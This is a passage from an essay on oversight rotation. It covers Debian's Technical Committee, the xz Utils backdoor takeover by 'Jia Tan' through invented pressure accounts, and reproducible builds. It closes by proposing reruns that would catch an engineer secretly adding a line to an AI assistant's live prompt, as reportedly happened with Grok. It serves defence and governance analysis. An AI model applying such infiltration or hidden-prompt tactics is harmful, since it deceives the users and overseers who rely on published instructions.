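The known end dates also make handovers easier to plan. By custom, the chair resigns whenever the committee's membership changes, and the committee holds a new election. In the Debian Technical Committee's *Resignation & call for votes to elect the Chair* (2025), Vernon offered to continue as chair but planned to step down after that year's recruitment, to give his successor "a year of handover time". Röhling had taken over by July 2026, while Vernon was still on the committee to advise him. This overlap is four times the NRC inspectors' usual three months.

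Rotation has worked smoothly in Debian partly because every overseer must already be a Debian developer. New members know the software and the people, so they have less to learn than a senator who joins an intelligence committee. They may also sympathise with maintainers, since most of them are maintainers too. When the committee votes on whether to overrule one of its members, that member generally can't take part.

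The committee still helps choose its successors, so it can entrench a point of view to some extent. Debian's developers elect their leader every year and can choose one who will reject the committee's candidates. But the leader can appoint only people the committee has recommended, unless the committee has five or fewer members. The committee and the leader can also agree to remove a member without proving misconduct, so terms on the committee are less secure than those Jonas Schuett and his co-authors proposed for AI ethics boards.

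Debian's constitution has the same wording on terms today as in 2015, though developers have amended other parts. The most relevant amendment, Debian's *General Resolution* (2015), fixed a drafting error from 2003 that had required more than a 3:1 majority to overrule a maintainer, so six overseers could not outvote two. Developers approved the correction by 208 votes to 3. Two amendments in 2022 changed the procedure for resolutions and made individual votes secret in project-wide ballots. Debian's vote index lists no constitutional amendment since.

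### Package maintainers without terms

The term rule doesn't apply to package maintainers. Some have looked after the same software for many years, and they decide what goes into it unless someone successfully challenges them.

The Debian Technical Committee's *Technical Committee resolution on /var/lock and systemd* (2025) shows that a challenge can reverse a decision by a package's maintainers. A new version of systemd had stopped ordinary programs from writing to a shared directory that some of them used to coordinate access to devices. Systemd's original authors, who work outside Debian, declined to restore the old behaviour, and the maintainers of Debian's systemd package closed a complaint about it without changing anything. The committee agreed that a newer method was technically better, but it overruled the maintainers and required the package to support the old method until the affected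 software had switched.

The decision changed the package and left its maintainers in place. Only the committee can give a Debian package to a different maintainer, and it is cautious about doing so. In 2012 it declined to replace the maintainer of the programming language Python, according to Debian's list of the committee's decisions. Debian also cannot compel volunteers to work, so a maintainer who loses a vote can leave someone else to write the code, but must not obstruct the decision.

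The cooperative's engineers are employees, so the board could require them to carry out a decision. In either case, though, a rotating committee deals mainly with disputes that someone brings to it, and the permanent maintainers make every other choice.

The same division of labour limits the damage a hostile newcomer to the committee could do. That person would gain one public vote out of eight and no new access to the software, whereas a newcomer who takes over as a maintainer can change what people install.

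### How "Jia Tan" gained control of xz Utils

Xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Many versions of the Linux operating system, including Debian, depend on it. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others' help between 2005 and 2008, and maintained the tools for years in his spare time.

Russ Cox, a programmer, reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, followed by others that still appear harmless.

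From April 2022 a second person, "Jigar Kumar", complained that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's contributions. "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Collin answered in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". They kept pressing him to hand it over, and Kumar wrote, "Why delay what your repo needs?" By the end of the month, Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

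Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and nobody used them on the project's mailing list again. One person or a group could have operated all the identities.

By December 2022, Tan was adding changes directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), did not need anyone's approval. Collin published his last release in January 2023, and Tan published the next one in March. Two days later, Tan arranged to receive reports of security problems that Google's automated tests found in the software. Tan, who could already change the code, now also controlled some of the evidence that might have exposed a problem in it.

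On 24 February 2024 Tan published a release with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Debian added the release to its development version two days later. Tan and another apparently invented person then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new releases quickly.

Andres Freund, a developer with no role in running xz, found the backdoor on 28 March while investigating a fault. He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to xz itself, as he explained in a message that Openwall (2024) published. Debian withdrew the new version the same day. The first backdoored release, which took the attacker 28 months to reach, had been out for less than five weeks.

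### One tired maintainer

A defender of rotation could reply that the real weakness was a lone maintainer whom nobody had replaced or helped. The complaints worked because Collin was exhausted. If three people had shared the work, none of them could have given control away alone, and a planned successor might have been ready before any stranger volunteered.

In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) accepts that overwork may have made xz especially vulnerable but says it is "not the whole story". Well-paid, rested maintainers also welcome help from strangers, and free software depends on this. A patient attacker would have a good chance of earning trust in many important projects.

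Both arguments are persuasive, but neither supports simply replacing one maintainer with another on a schedule. Xz changed its maintainer, and the newcomer gained as much unchecked control as Collin had held. With a fixed term, the attacker would also have known when the next vacancy was due.

Regular rotation gives an infiltrator more vacancies to aim for. Suppose that each new engineer at the cooperative has a 1% chance of being hostile. If six engineers serve nine-year terms, the cooperative hires six people every nine years, and the chance that at least one is hostile is

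1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

With three-year terms it hires 18 people in the same period, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. Shorter terms would also leave a hostile engineer less time to act, but Tan published the backdoor only 11 months after taking over releases.

Requiring a second engineer's approval would reduce the risk much more. In a team of six, the chance that at least two are hostile is about 0.15% if their chances are independent. They may not be, because a group that invented Kumar and Ens to help Tan could also have invented a second reviewer. The cooperative should therefore verify its engineers' identities and have different people hire them.

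According to *xz backdoor*, a statement Collin published under his online name (Larhzu, 2024), Tan had access only to the parts of the project hosted on GitHub, not to its main website or Collin's own copies of the code. Collin's remaining control made it easier for him to take the project back. A copy of the statement on RIPE's mailing list shows that by 30 March he had also changed the project's email address so that messages went only to him, so the immediate remedy for the infiltration was to rely on one person again.

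### Checking the program instead of the person

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a computer builds it into the program that users install. Someone who controls the build could insert something that is not in the published code. Reproducible builds help detect this. They let anyone produce an identical program, bit for bit, from the same source code and build tools, so a difference reveals that something changed, as heise online's *Debian 14* explains.

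In May 2026 Debian began blocking new packages that fail this test from the version it is preparing for release, along with updates to packages that used to pass and no longer do. Paul Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". It's FOSS reported that month that, among packages that run on any type of processor, 23,731 passed and 414 failed, a success rate of 98.3%.

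Maintainers can ask for exceptions if they explain why they can't fix a package. In a follow-up message, Gevers stressed that the check uses the programs that Debian distributes. A separate project tests whether packages come out the same when build conditions vary, but users mainly need to know whether someone can reproduce the program they have installed.

This check complements rotation because it does not depend on who holds a post. A new maintainer can verify a predecessor's work without trusting that person, and outsiders can check it without waiting for anyone's term to end. An infiltrator who tampered with the build would have to deceive everyone who repeated it.

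Reproducible builds alone would probably not have exposed the xz backdoor, though. Debian built the program from a bundle of source files that Tan had prepared and signed, and anyone rebuilding it from that bundle would have got the same backdoored program. Part of the malicious code was in the bundle but missing from the project's public record of changes, so comparing the two could have revealed it. But release bundles often contain extra files for innocent reasons, and a reviewer would have had to examine each difference. After the discovery, at least two other operating systems switched to building xz directly from the public record, although that record also contained part of the backdoor, disguised as test data. One of Tan's first harmless contributions, in November 2021, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, so Tan evidently knew about them.

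The cooperative could apply the same idea to its assistant by letting outsiders rerun the published instructions, code and model on the original documents and check whether the result matched the summary members received. The engineers would need to save the model's version and any random settings, because the same instructions can otherwise produce different wording. This test would catch a line that an engineer added to the live prompt but left out of the public copy, as happened with Grok. It would miss a slant in the published instructions or the model itself, because the rerun would repeat the same misleading summary.
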